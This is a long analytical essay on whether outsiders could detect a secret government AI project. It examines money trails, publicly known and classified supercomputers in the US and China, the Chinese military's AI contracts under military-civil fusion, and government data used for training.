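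For a bank, this mostly means comparing customers and payments with lists of names, which works badly against a new front company because it isn't on any list yet. Open Ownership's *Spotting risks by combining beneficial ownership, public procurement and sanctions data* shows how ownership records can reveal indirect connections to a listed person, but only if the records are accurate. A bank may also see little of the deal. It gets shipping documents with a letter of credit, but an ordinary transfer may include only two names, an amount and a vague description.

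There seems to be no published estimate of how often banks detect proliferation financing, and one would be hard to make, since nobody can count the payments that banks missed. The known cases are not encouraging, because employees exposed BNL's lending and informants exposed Khan. Wasil and colleagues cite a success for bank reporting, but in a bribery case, where a report of suspicious activity in the early 2010s led to the seizure of over $100 million.

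The Cairo Review's *Beyond Sanctions* describes the field as newer than work on other kinds of money laundering, but says the networks have many weaknesses. CNAS (2020), an American think tank, argues that cutting off North Korea's money is possible in theory but would take political will and technical skill in every country, because the business would otherwise move to wherever enforcement is weakest.

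### Following the money to an AI project

Wasil and colleagues propose that banks flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware and watch payments to known chip makers, and that governments compare the results with customs data. They expect shell companies to be the obvious way to evade these checks.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) suggests a public database modeled on one at the IAEA. The agency's system collects news, scientific papers and other open sources twice a day, and analysts check the entries by hand. An AI version could include company disclosures, patents and shipping information on hardware. Krawec rates the idea highly feasible because independent researchers could build the database without anyone's permission. It would help with the second and third steps of the method, though it would contain few records of private payments.

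Centrifuge parts can be hard to recognize, although a common objection is that they are distinctive goods while cloud computing and salaries are not. Iraq's iron and SCOPE's aluminum parts had plausible ordinary uses, and trained officials could not identify the aluminum parts from photographs. AI chips are easier to recognize because few companies make them and each model has a name. Investigators have already applied this tracing method to AI servers in the Megaspeed case. But many ordinary businesses also buy such chips, so recognizing them does not show what a buyer will do with them.

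The second half of the objection is stronger. Suppose a front company rents 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips for a year at $2 per chip per hour. It would pay about $17.5 million, or just under $1.5 million a month. Its bank would see regular payments to a well-known cloud provider, much like those of any growing software firm. The provider would be a better place to look than the bank, because it could learn more from how the customer uses the chips. Salaries reveal even less than the cloud payments, because a programmer's pay looks the same whether the work is a secret AI model or a shopping app.

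Iraq and Libya also had to import most of what they needed, so foreign companies and banks held the records. Foreign investigators can trace almost nothing when a state pays its own citizens in its own currency through its own banks. Scher and Thiergart's expectation of a substantial money trail is therefore most convincing for a project that buys chips abroad, and much less convincing for a research team that uses computers its government already owns.

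Even with a complete set of invoices, analysts could misjudge a state's AI program, as they misjudged Libya's nuclear program, because the chips may be sitting in boxes for lack of electricity or competent engineers.

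## Classified supercomputers in the United States and unlisted ones in China

An analyst who has traced every chip to its buyer still has to find out what the buyer does with the chips. The American nuclear weapons laboratories are easy to trace chips to because they announce their largest computers years in advance, enter them in public rankings, and classify only the work. For about five years China did roughly the opposite, keeping computers out of the rankings while its scientists published research done on those machines.

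The main ranking of supercomputers is the TOP500, which a group of computer scientists publishes every June and November. It ranks machines by how fast they solve a very large set of linear equations. The fastest exceed one exaflop, or a quintillion calculations per second. Operators choose whether to enter, run the test themselves and submit the result.

### From a public ranking to a classified network

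The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department, looks after American nuclear weapons. The United States has not tested one since 1992, so its laboratories depend on computer simulations. One of these laboratories, Lawrence Livermore in California, has the fastest computer in the country, El Capitan.

The government announced the $600 million contract for El Capitan in 2019. The machine entered the TOP500 in first place in November 2024, with 1.742 exaflops, and stayed there for a year and a half. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory also published an account of the 85-megawatt power and cooling project, including an aerial photograph of the cooling towers.

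A new machine usually spends its first months on an open network, where the manufacturer's engineers can repair it without security clearances and outside scientists can expose its faults by running demanding research on it. The laboratory then moves it to a classified network, which is cut off from the internet and accessible only to people with clearances. Livermore had done this before with an older machine, Sequoia. According to *Sequoia supercomputer transitions to classified work*, researchers ran record simulations on all 1,572,864 of its processor cores before the move.

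Officials even told reporters that they expected El Capitan's move in mid-March 2025 (Salem, 2024, *Wrap up*). The move may have slipped, because *El Capitan System Readiness* (Bertsch and LeGendre, 2025) gives September 30, 2025 as the completion date for certifying that the machine was ready for the classified environment. Researchers without clearances can use a smaller companion, Tuolumne, which was planned to have 10 to 15 percent of El Capitan's performance (Tom's Hardware, *Tuolumne is El Capitan's Little Brother with 200+ PetaFLOPS Performance*).

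El Capitan's existence, owner and general purpose are public, but outsiders cannot learn which simulations it runs, what the results are, or how much of its time goes to AI.

### OpenAI's models at Los Alamos

Venado, a smaller machine at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, also went from unclassified to classified work. It opened in April 2024 and spent about a year on unclassified research, including studies of materials and disease. On January 30, 2025, OpenAI and the government announced that one of the company's reasoning models would run on it (Axios, *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs*, 2025). The laboratory said at the time that Venado would move to a classified network.

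By late August the move was complete and Venado was running OpenAI's o3, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). Researchers at all three NNSA laboratories (Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia) share the supercomputer. Los Alamos said they would study subjects including the aging of plutonium and protection against biological threats.

OpenAI had released o3 to the public in April, so outsiders knew fairly well what the model could do, but not what the weapons scientists asked it or whether the answers were useful.

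### What the laboratories disclose about classified AI

Much more of this work began to appear in press releases with the Genesis Mission, which the White House announced in November 2025. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) describes it as an Energy Department-led effort to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade. It had 297 projects by October 2026, according to *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (Department of Energy, 2026).

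The NNSA has a part in the mission, and several of its announcements concern classified work:

- It asked companies for ideas on developing and using AI on classified systems, with replies due by January 23, 2026. NNSA said that it wanted "self-improving AI models for advanced physics and engineering".
- In June 2026 it publicized Aires Tide, a flight test vehicle that it had developed with the help of AI (NNSA (2026)).
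- Also in June, Livermore's new Lynx cluster went into service. A laboratory official said it would handle some classified work and that his colleagues were still working out how to use AI on it (Nextgov/FCW's *Lynx supercomputing cluster enters production at Lawrence Livermore* (2026)).
- At the end of that month it launched a cloud system with Amazon for nuclear weapons information classified as secret. The system will house the NNSA's first Genesis workloads, according to NNSA (2026).
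- In July it unveiled two supercomputers for Los Alamos, called Mission and Vision. NNSA (2026) named the builder (Hewlett Packard Enterprise), the chips (Nvidia's Vera Rubin) and the expected years of full deployment (2027 and 2028), but not the price or the number of chips.

These announcements reveal that the NNSA wants to develop AI models on classified systems, which no satellite photograph could show. Outsiders will find it harder to learn how much progress the agency has made. Livermore, Los Alamos and the Energy Department's headquarters did not respond to Scientific American's request for comment for an article on the mission.

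### The National Security Agency's computers

The National Security Agency does not publicize its computers in this way. Most of what the public knows about them has come from journalists, contractors and a city water department.

Oak Ridge, the old Manhattan Project site in Tennessee, now has one of the world's best-known open supercomputing centers. In 2012 the journalist James Bamford reported in *Wired* that the National Security Agency was also developing code-breaking computers there, in a building called the Multiprogram Research Facility. Some of his information came from former intelligence officials, and there are no official performance figures to check it against. The site is a good place for a secret computer because observers could attribute the power lines, deliveries and computer scientists to the open center next door.

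The agency's data center near Bluffdale, Utah, was too large to go unnoticed. The government built it openly, at a cost of about $1.5 billion and with a power supply of 65 megawatts. When the *Salt Lake Tribune* asked the city for the center's water records, the agency objected that someone could use them to calculate the center's computing power. In 2014 a state committee ordered their release anyway.

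A supplier revealed more about what the agency wanted computers for. In 2021 Hewlett Packard Enterprise announced that it had won a $2 billion contract to provide the agency with computing for AI and data analysis over ten years, using equipment in a commercial data center. The company had reason to publicize the contract to its shareholders, and the agency apparently did not object.

### China's unlisted machines

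The Chinese computer Sunway TaihuLight led the TOP500 supercomputer ranking in 2017. China stopped submitting its fastest machines around 2021, after the United States put several Chinese supercomputing organizations on the Entity List, whose members need a license to receive controlled American goods. Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the ranking, has said Chinese researchers told him they were not allowed to submit (Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* (2026)). An unnamed Chinese scientist said in 2022 that submissions had "halted indefinitely" because of worsening relations with the United States, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*.

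By then two unlisted machines had probably passed one exaflop. In April 2021 someone at a Chinese computing facility told The Next Platform, a trade publication, about successful test runs in March. The source was unhappy that so much engineering would get no recognition abroad. The publication confirmed the story in October. In November David Kahaner, who ran an organization that follows Asian technology, gave further details at a conference, some of which matched peer-reviewed papers (Data Center Dynamics).

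The Sunway machine, known as OceanLight, also appeared in an entry for the Gordon Bell Prize, the main award for scientific work on supercomputers. A Chinese team used it to simulate a Google quantum computer and finished in 304 seconds a task that Google had expected to take an ordinary supercomputer 10,000 years. The team won the prize in November 2021.

To win, a team has to show how well its program runs on a large machine, so a paper like this can reveal a good deal about the hardware. OceanLight has about 41.93 million cores, and Glenn K. Lockwood's *New Sunway*, a technical reference page, lists 390 cores per chip. Dividing the two gives about 107,500 chips, an estimate that requires no spying or satellite imagery.

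Performance was harder to determine. The early figures below are Kahaner's, as reported by Data Center Dynamics, and the later ones are from Morgan (2026), *A Deep Dive On China’s “LineShine” All-CPU, Exaflops-Class Supercomputer*.

| Machine | Early estimate, in exaflops | Later estimate, in exaflops |
|---|---|---|
| OceanLight, in Qingdao | 1.3 peak, 1.05 sustained | 1.22 sustained |
| Tianhe-3, in Guangzhou | 1.7 peak, 1.3 sustained | 2.05 peak, 1.57 sustained, after an expansion by late 2023 |

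Even the dates are uncertain. The Next Platform reported in 2021 that both machines had run the test in March of that year, but Morgan, its co-editor, now dates the start of Tianhe-3 to October. Either way, China had a machine of this class before the United States, whose first, Frontier, went into service in May 2022.

Morgan thinks that China deliberately let enough information reach American experts for the machines to become known, and The Next Platform called the prize papers a "soft announce". A government that wanted nobody to know would have stopped the prize entry, so this case doesn't show that outsiders can uncover a secret supercomputer in about seven months. China did withhold the official score, perhaps to avoid provoking more sanctions. The Next Platform also suggested vanity as a motive, since Frontier would soon have pushed the Chinese machines out of first place.

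Years later, some observers were still unsure how many such machines there were. After visiting a workshop in Beijing, Dongarra told Ling, a reporter, that China might have three. China's national ranking left them all out.

In June 2026 China returned to the top of the TOP500 list. Its new machine in Shenzhen, LineShine, scored 2.198 exaflops and pushed El Capitan into second place, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). LineShine kept the lead in November. Tom's Hardware suggests that China was willing to submit it because it reportedly received no public money and does not depend on Western parts that the United States could cut off.

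That fits the idea that fear of sanctions had caused the silence. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) gives the number of cores, the memory and the power draw, but LineShine's owners had not stated who manufactures the processor. This is the one detail they still withhold, and it also fits the idea, because a chip factory is easier to sanction than a finished computer. Morgan and others believe that Huawei helped design the processor.

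### Publishing in secret

Scientists at the American laboratories can publish for colleagues who have clearances, which partly remedies the kind of frustration felt by the engineer who spoke to The Next Platform.

The law treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment someone creates it. A weapons scientist who finishes a paper first gives it to a reviewer, who decides whether it contains classified information. If it doesn't, the laboratory gives it a release number and the scientist can send it to an ordinary journal. The announcement about o3 on Venado has a release number beginning with LA-UR, for "Los Alamos Unlimited Release", so it went through this process too. Scientists can present classified papers at closed meetings such as the Nuclear Explosives Code Developers' Conference. The National Security Agency has had an internal technical journal since 1956.

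That audience is small and cannot help an author who later wants a university job. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British code-breaking agency GCHQ, invented a way for strangers to exchange encrypted messages without first sharing a secret key. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology independently found the same method in 1977 and became famous for it. GCHQ did not reveal Cocks's work until 1997.

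Institutions also want credit, because it helps them recruit and raise money. Sun Yat-sen University's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* states the university's role in its headline. Prize submissions are another source of information about the machine. According to Dongarra, LineShine users made 14 submissions connected with the Gordon Bell prizes in 2026, and six became finalists.

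AI has already produced a leak of this kind. In 2022 a team that included researchers from Tsinghua University presented BaGuaLu, a system for training very large AI models across nearly all of OceanLight. China was still keeping the machine off the TOP500, but anyone who read the paper could learn that scientists were trying to train AI on it. (The experiment tested whether the training would run at that size. It did not produce a model that rivaled the leading ones.)

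A secret AI project could forbid such papers. Private AI companies already keep many of their methods secret, and their staff accept this partly because they are very well paid and partly because the finished product is famous. A programmer on a secret government model would not work on a famous product and would probably be paid less.

### Compared with a frontier AI cluster

These computers are large for scientific machines but much smaller than the data centers of the leading AI companies. The last column below gives estimates of their capacity in H100-equivalents, based on each chip's peak speed in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. The last row is based on plans for OpenAI's Abilene site that the *Financial Times* reported in 2025.

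| Machine | Main chips | Power, in megawatts | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venado | 2,560 | About 3, at most 1 kilowatt per chip | About 2,600 |
| OceanLight | About 107,500 | About 35, according to early reports | About 6,000 |
| LineShine | 45,360 | 42 | About 11,000 |
| El Capitan | About 46,000 | 30 to 36 | About 46,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, as planned | About 400,000 | 1,200 | About 1 million |

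(The range for El Capitan is there because TOP500's efficiency figure implies about 30 megawatts, while Dongarra gives 36.)

LineShine ranks above El Capitan in the TOP500 but has only about a quarter of El Capitan's capacity for AI, because it has no graphics processors or similar chips. Abilene would have more than 20 times El Capitan's AI capacity and draw over 30 times as much power. A government could not pass off a site that large as another supercomputer at a weapons laboratory.

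But a state willing to stay a couple of years behind would need much less. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations to train its largest Llama 3 model, which was among the best in the world in mid-2024. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations per second, and a well-run training job uses perhaps 40 percent of that. El Capitan would then manage about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ per second and finish in 24 days. LineShine would take a little over three months. Both estimates are probably optimistic, because neither machine was designed mainly for training AI models. Still, Livermore could train such a model without changing the building, on a computer the public has known about since 2019.

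Outsiders can use El Capitan's published chip count to calculate the largest model it could train in a year, even if they don't know whether anyone has tried.

The TOP500 is becoming less useful for this purpose. Most cloud companies do not submit their AI systems (Tech Wire Asia, 2026). The November 2026 list had only 27 new machines, the fewest in its history, and Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, connects this with AI data centers absorbing the new hardware. It is therefore normal for an AI cluster to be missing from the list, whereas in 2021 experts asked questions when a Chinese exascale machine was absent.

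The American laboratories are a good precedent for using AI in secret but a weaker one for developing it. OpenAI had already hired the researchers, bought the chips and trained o3 in public view. Los Alamos needed only a copy of the model and 2,560 chips it already owned, which left very little to hide. A government that wanted its own frontier model would have to build a team and find far more computing power, or take over a company that had both.

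Renting the computing power would also weaken the limit that public specifications provide. The NNSA has announced that Amazon helped build its secret cloud, but a cloud can grow with its customer's needs without an opening ceremony or an entry in a ranking.

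## Military-civil fusion and the Chinese military's AI contracts

The Chinese military also rents computing power from a commercial provider. WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, found that the military's Joint Logistics Support Force had awarded Paratera, a listed computing company, a 20-million-yuan contract (about $2.8 million) for time on AI chips. At $2 per chip per hour, that would pay for about 160 Nvidia H100s for a year. The military sends its jobs to chips in an ordinary data center, so no chips go to a military address.

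Military-civil fusion is China's policy of joining civilian and military work. The policy and many of the contracts are public, but so many civilian organizations do a little military work that outsiders have trouble telling which ones matter.

### How fusion became national strategy

Deng Xiaoping's policy was nearly the opposite of military-civil fusion. From 1978 he encouraged the state's weapons makers to produce civilian goods as well, to help the economy and make the factories more efficient. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) dates military-civil fusion to 2007, when President Hu Jintao introduced it. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in March 2015. He wanted civilian technology to reach China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and civilian firms to compete with the big state-owned companies for its contracts.

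In January 2017 the Communist Party set up a Central Commission for Military-Civil Fusion Development, headed by Xi Jinping. Other bodies do most of the practical work. The Central Military Commission commands the PLA, and the State Administration for Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense supervises the arms industry. Local governments have opened industrial parks with "military-civil fusion" in their names.

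Officials then began to use the phrase less. Xi's report to the 2017 party congress included it, but his report to the next congress, in 2022, left it out and spoke of an integrated national strategic system. McFaul and colleagues consider the reasons unclear and the goals unchanged. One possible reason is US visa policy. Since 2020 the United States has refused visas to many Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to organizations that support military-civil fusion, so a university that advertised its fusion work could make it harder for its own students to get visas. An analyst who measured the policy by counting the phrase in official documents would have wrongly concluded that China was giving it up.

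In March 2023 the party created the Central Science and Technology Commission. The published reform plan gave it authority over national research priorities, major projects and the national laboratories, as well as responsibility for coordinating military-civil fusion in science and technology. The Ministry of Science and Technology, which does the commission's staff work, publishes a budget, but the commission publishes neither a budget nor its plans. If China's leaders wanted to start a secret AI program, this commission would be a natural place to organize it, and foreign analysts would have no commission budget or plans to check for signs of it.

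### Employers, funders and customers

An outsider can usually learn something about a researcher's work from who employs the researcher, who funds the work and who buys the result. Military-civil fusion makes all three harder to interpret.

The employers with the clearest military ties are the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of public universities that work closely with the PLA:

- Beihang University
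- Beijing Institute of Technology
- Harbin Engineering University
- Harbin Institute of Technology
- Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics
- Nanjing University of Science and Technology
- Northwestern Polytechnical University

Unlike the closed institutes of the nuclear program, these universities have websites, foreign partners and ordinary students. A Beihang address on a paper suggests a military connection, but the author may work on airliners, and researchers at civilian universities may have military connections too. Shanghai Jiao Tong University has signed research agreements with the state's aircraft and shipbuilding groups, and its president praised its fusion work in a 2022 speech. In 2017 Tsinghua University, probably China's best-known technical university, announced plans for a military-civil fusion laboratory. Researchers in such joint laboratories can still publish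 under the university's name.

Funding can be just as misleading. On September 30, 2026, MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned that the China General Technology Research Institute was paying for academic research on behalf of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. AsiaOne's *UK accuses China of using academics to spy on AI* (2026) reported that more than 100 academics based in Britain had contributed to the institute's projects. MI5 accepted that many of them had acted in good faith because the institute had obscured its links to the ministry (China Money Network's *MI5 Issues Spy Alert to UK Universities Over Chinese Front Company* (2026)). China rejected the accusation as a fabrication (Stan's *‘Imaginary and purely fabricated’* (2026)).

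Three weeks later, Bloomberg reported that four co-founders of Zhipu, a leading Chinese AI developer now called Z.AI, had taken part in research that the institute had partly funded. EconoTimes' *Four Z.AI Founders Joined Research Partly Funded by Institute Flagged by MI5* (2026) notes that MI5's alert had not mentioned the company or the project. The ministry may have been cultivating the founders, or they may simply have accepted money from an innocuous-sounding institute, as the British academics did.

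A supplier may not know who will end up using its work. In January 2026 the chairman of a congressional committee described documents showing that Nvidia had given technical support to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of commercial products, for a model that the PLA later used (House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026)).

The drone maker Sichuan Tengden combines all of these complications. A former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute founded it in 2016, and two provincial-level governments invested in it, yet it reports no state ownership. It sold the PLA's Rocket Force a complete combat drone, which has flown missions around Japan and Taiwan. McFaul and colleagues describe this as one of the first known sales of its kind by a company outside the state-owned arms industry.

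### Nearly 3,000 contract notices

McFaul and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected contract award notices that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They searched the notices by keyword, used language models to sort them and extract the details, and checked a sample by hand. They found 2,857 AI-related awards to 1,560 organizations.

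The researchers checked the websites and business registrations of the 338 organizations that had won at least two contracts. They counted a company as a "nontraditional vendor" if it did not report being state-owned.

| Type of supplier | Number | Total value disclosed, in millions | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | $242.9 | $747,000 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | $100.8 | $170,000 |
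| Universities and research institutes | 55 | $43.4 | $161,000 |

The old defense establishment still accounts for 11 of the 15 organizations with the most contracts. The largest winner, the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, won 90, and the Seven Sons together won 114. But the nontraditional vendors won 764, more than either of the other groups, and two thirds of these firms were less than 15 years old. They won about the same share of the contracts they bid for as the state companies did, though this comparison is shaky because the notices name only the three most competitive bidders.

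Public contract notices exposed military work at universities that specialists had considered fairly safe. Foreign institutions that want to avoid military partners often consult a tracker by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which rates Chinese universities by risk. Of the 51 universities that had won at least two contracts, the tracker rated 14 as medium or low risk and did not list another eight. East China Normal University, rated low, had won five contracts, including one for software to help unmanned vehicles understand their surroundings.

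The number of awards was also growing. It rose from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, or about 20 percent. (The study gives 16 percent, which does not match its own counts.)

The data leaves out classified contracts, and the authors say that the published AI notices are only a small fraction of the PLA's published purchasing. Their definition of AI is broad enough to include virtual-reality equipment and logistics systems. Vendors report their own ownership, so some of the nontraditional vendors almost certainly have state ties that they don't mention. Winning a small public contract can also lead to larger ones that the PLA offers by invitation only, so the notice may be the only visible part of a much longer relationship.

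The data is also weak evidence about frontier AI, because a state secretly building a frontier model would be very unlikely to advertise for bids. The notices are for products such as drone simulators, translation software and target-recognition programs. About three quarters of them give a price, and those prices total $535.5 million over two years, less than the United States paid for the supercomputer El Capitan. The average is around $256,000, which might pay a few engineers for a year.

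Other purchasing records reveal more about what the military intends to do. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, in *China's Military AI Wish List*, read thousands of requests for proposals from the same two years, which describe what the PLA wants before anyone has won the contract. They found requests for AI in every domain of warfare, including systems that help commanders make decisions. A request doesn't show that anybody managed to build the thing, of course. WireScreen found a January 2024 request from a cyber unit for servers with chips of the same class as Nvidia's A100. It required them to run hashcat, a popular password-cracking program. The chips alone could have been for almost anything, but the required software gave away at least one use. (WireScreen sells this kind of data and published the finding in its own press material, so it had a reason to pick striking examples.)

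### What military researchers publish

Chinese military researchers still publish a good deal, unlike the Soviet nuclear physicists, who stopped. In August 2026 Reuters reported on more than 80 Chinese papers and patents that describe distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026). Some of the stronger models were American. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, had analyzed over 60 of the papers. Reuters verified them and found about two dozen more cases.

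One of the papers came from PLA Unit 96941, a military intelligence and cyberwarfare unit in Beijing. Such five-digit numbers are cover names, like the Soviet post-office boxes, but this one appeared on a published paper. The researchers wrote that outside models were unsuitable for classified information, so they used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarize software code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run inside military networks. At the North University of China, which has close ties to the weapons industry, researchers used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to produce training data for a system that monitors social media. Other papers describe shrinking image-processing models to fit on drones and other field equipment.

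These papers are good evidence that particular units have tried particular methods, but not that the PLA uses the results, since a paper can describe a prototype that nobody adopted. Eighty documents on one subject can't show how common the practice is. They also concern small, specialized systems, so they reveal no more about a frontier project than the contract notices do.

*China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes the findings of *New York Times* correspondent Chris Buckley, who in November reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies and interviewed experts and former American officials. In the studies, Chinese researchers worry that AI will help the United States find and destroy China's nuclear missiles before China can fire them. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that AI could reduce the time the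 United States takes to decide whether to use nuclear weapons from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. China is also testing AI to help its own missiles get past defenses.

This review shows what worries Chinese military scholars, which is useful because a worried state has a motive to build something in secret. It can't show whether China's leaders share the worry or have funded a response. The 90-second figure is a Chinese estimate of what American forces might be able to do, and the two researchers presumably had no inside knowledge of American plans.

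All research of this kind is limited to papers that were cleared for release, because military authors need permission to publish. In 1942, Flerov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had stopped by comparing the current journals with earlier ones. It would be much harder to notice if a few Chinese teams stopped writing about large models while hundreds of others kept publishing about drones.

### DeepSeek on military networks and visitors at Zhipu

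On November 20, 2026, two committees of the House of Representatives published a joint report on Chinese AI models. Most of the investigation concerned American companies that use them, according to the foreword by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner, the Select Committee on China. But the committees also examined Chinese military purchasing records, which IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes in some detail:

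| Date of notice | What the military wanted |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM models, running on a military office network |
| January 2026 | Servers for a command information system that could run DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax's models on a network without internet access, to develop software and AI agents |
| July 2, 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen to help write and check medical records |
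| July 10, 2026 | DeepSeek for a cyber range, where personnel practice attacking computer systems |

The notices are specific about the models, but they record only what the military wanted to buy. The committees did not identify any real operation in which the military had used DeepSeek. The notices also don't show that the developers were involved. These models have open weights, meaning anyone can download the trained model and run it on their own computers. Airbnb, which uses a customized version of Qwen for customer support, told the committees that it had never paid a Chinese developer or signed an agreement with one. A PLA unit could use Qwen in the same way, possibly without Alibaba's knowledge.

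The committees also reported that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The bureau is thought to handle intercepted communications, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company. They did not say what the visitors discussed, so the visitors might have been commissioning a cyber weapon or attending a sales presentation.

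Procurement databases do not record who enters an office. The committees received classified briefings and attached a classified annex to their report, so an intelligence agency may well have supplied this finding, though the committees do not appear to have said so. If one did, the public cannot check the report's most interesting claim, although anyone who still has access to the purchasing records can check the rest.

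### The databases that closed

Those records have become harder to access. China passed a Data Security Law in 2021, and rules that took effect in September 2022 required companies to pass a government security review before sending important data abroad. Database companies grew cautious, and foreign researchers began to lose access to services they had used for years.

The losses affected several kinds of records:

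- Qichacha and Tianyancha, two popular services for looking up Chinese companies, became difficult or impossible to use from abroad. Wind, a financial data company in Shanghai, stopped giving some foreign clients details of who owned a business.
- In April 2023 CNKI, China's main database of academic work, suspended many foreign universities' access to theses, conference papers, statistical yearbooks and census data. Most of its journals stayed available.
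- Many government websites, including some that publish tenders, stopped loading for visitors with foreign internet addresses.

The *Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2023 that the restrictions were partly a reaction to American think-tank reports based on such data. CSET had published a study of the PLA's AI contracts in 2021. If the newspaper was right, open-source observers helped bring about the restrictions on their own sources by showing what could be found in them.

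Doctoral theses may be the most serious loss. They can run to hundreds of pages and often name the supervisor, the grants and the equipment, while journal articles are short and usually tidied up before publication. Analysts also need ownership records to trace procurement networks. When a record is missing, foreign analysts can no longer easily tell whether it never existed, was deleted, or is only invisible from abroad.

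The closure is far from complete. McFaul and colleagues gathered their notices from 2023 and 2024, after most of these restrictions had begun, though one set from early 2023 is missing. WireScreen built a business on such records. The military has reason to leave some of them open, because a tender has to reach possible bidders. At least 3,789 organizations bid for the contracts in the CSET study, and a notice meant for so many readers is hard to keep from foreigners. The PLA could instead invite a few trusted suppliers, but it would lose much of the competition that fusion was supposed to create.

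### Is fusion overstated?

Some specialists think that American officials exaggerate the reach of military-civil fusion. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argued in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021) that Washington often treated an ambitious and unfinished policy as if it already controlled every Chinese company. Many firms have good reasons to avoid military work, which brings paperwork and secrecy rules and can drive away foreign customers. The average contract for a nontraditional vendor is worth $170,000, too little to make up for being placed on an American sanctions list.

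The American label is broad. A 2021 law requires the Department of Defense to list Chinese military companies that operate in the United States, and the department published the latest list with its *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026). When explaining such designations, the department called the carmaker BYD a "military-civil fusion contributor" because of its ties to China's industry ministry and to a fusion enterprise zone. Neither tie shows that BYD makes anything for the PLA.

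The CSET data also gives the skeptics some support. State companies won the largest contracts and remain protected from competition for most major weapons. McFaul and colleagues can't tell whether fusion policy caused the rise of the newer suppliers. Seventy-three of those firms opened between 2015 and 2017, while Xi was promoting the policy, but Chinese technology companies of every kind were multiplying in those years.

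The usual reply is that a reluctant company may still have to help. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations to assist state intelligence work, and a firm would find it hard to refuse in practice. Open weights weaken the objection further, since the PLA can use a company's best published model without asking. Most Chinese firms probably do no military work, but 243 nontraditional vendors won repeat AI contracts in two years, so the policy has had some effect.

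The skeptics seem right about the typical company, and anyone who treats every Chinese AI firm as a branch of the PLA will waste a lot of time on firms like BYD. But a secret frontier project would need only one or two good laboratories, not hundreds of willing companies, and those laboratories could readily explain military visitors, state money and shared staff as part of military-civil fusion. That may be one reason two committees with access to classified briefings claimed no more than moderate confidence about what the visits to Zhipu meant.

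## Government-held data as training material

A Chinese laboratory with state ties may also receive data from the government, which outsiders would find harder to notice than a grant or a contract. The government can share data without any payment, and an official can do it by giving the laboratory's staff access to a government computer.

Private developers leave traces when they license data, copy it from websites or pay to have it labeled. A state that trains a model on its own records can avoid leaving these traces. It already owns the records, so it doesn't need to license them or copy them from outside websites. Officials have often labeled the data already during their ordinary work. For example, an identity-card database links names to faces, and a court file links evidence to the verdict.

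Tax offices are known to hold tax returns, but it is hard to find out whether anyone has copied them into a training set.

| Government records | What a model could learn from them | Where a trace might still appear |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance video | Recognizing and following faces | Purchases of cameras and software |
| Health records | Diagnosing disease | Contracts with outside developers |
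| Tax and court records | Spotting fraud, predicting rulings | Software purchases, published judgments |
| Telecommunications records | Mapping who knows whom and where they go | Complaints or leaks from phone companies |
| Scientific and weapons data | Simulating materials and explosions | Research papers, official announcements |
| Intercepted communications | Transcribing and translating speech | Little, unless an insider talks |

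Chinese court data has left such a trace because courts trade it, which no government does with its intercepted phone calls. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) describes courts that buy AI products to gather data on rulings, and markets where courts and companies then trade that data.

### Measuring police data by counting cameras

The best evidence of what government data is worth to a developer comes from facial recognition in China. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) asked whether companies that worked for the police went on to release more software, and whether access to data was the reason. In August 2018, for example, a police department in Heilongjiang province hired a company to supply a system that could store and analyze at least 30 million facial images. A company with such access can use police data to improve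 its algorithms, then sell similar software to shops that want to track their customers.

The three economists could not observe how much data each company received, so they estimated it:

1. They identified 7,837 Chinese companies that make facial-recognition software, mostly through the business database Tianyancha.
2. They searched nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, in a database that the Ministry of Finance maintains, and found 28,023 that involved at least one of these companies.
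3. They used 5,837 other contracts to count the high-resolution cameras that local governments had bought, and divided the number by each area's population.
4. They called a police contract "data-rich" if the area had more cameras per person than the median when the police awarded it, and "data-scarce" if it had fewer.
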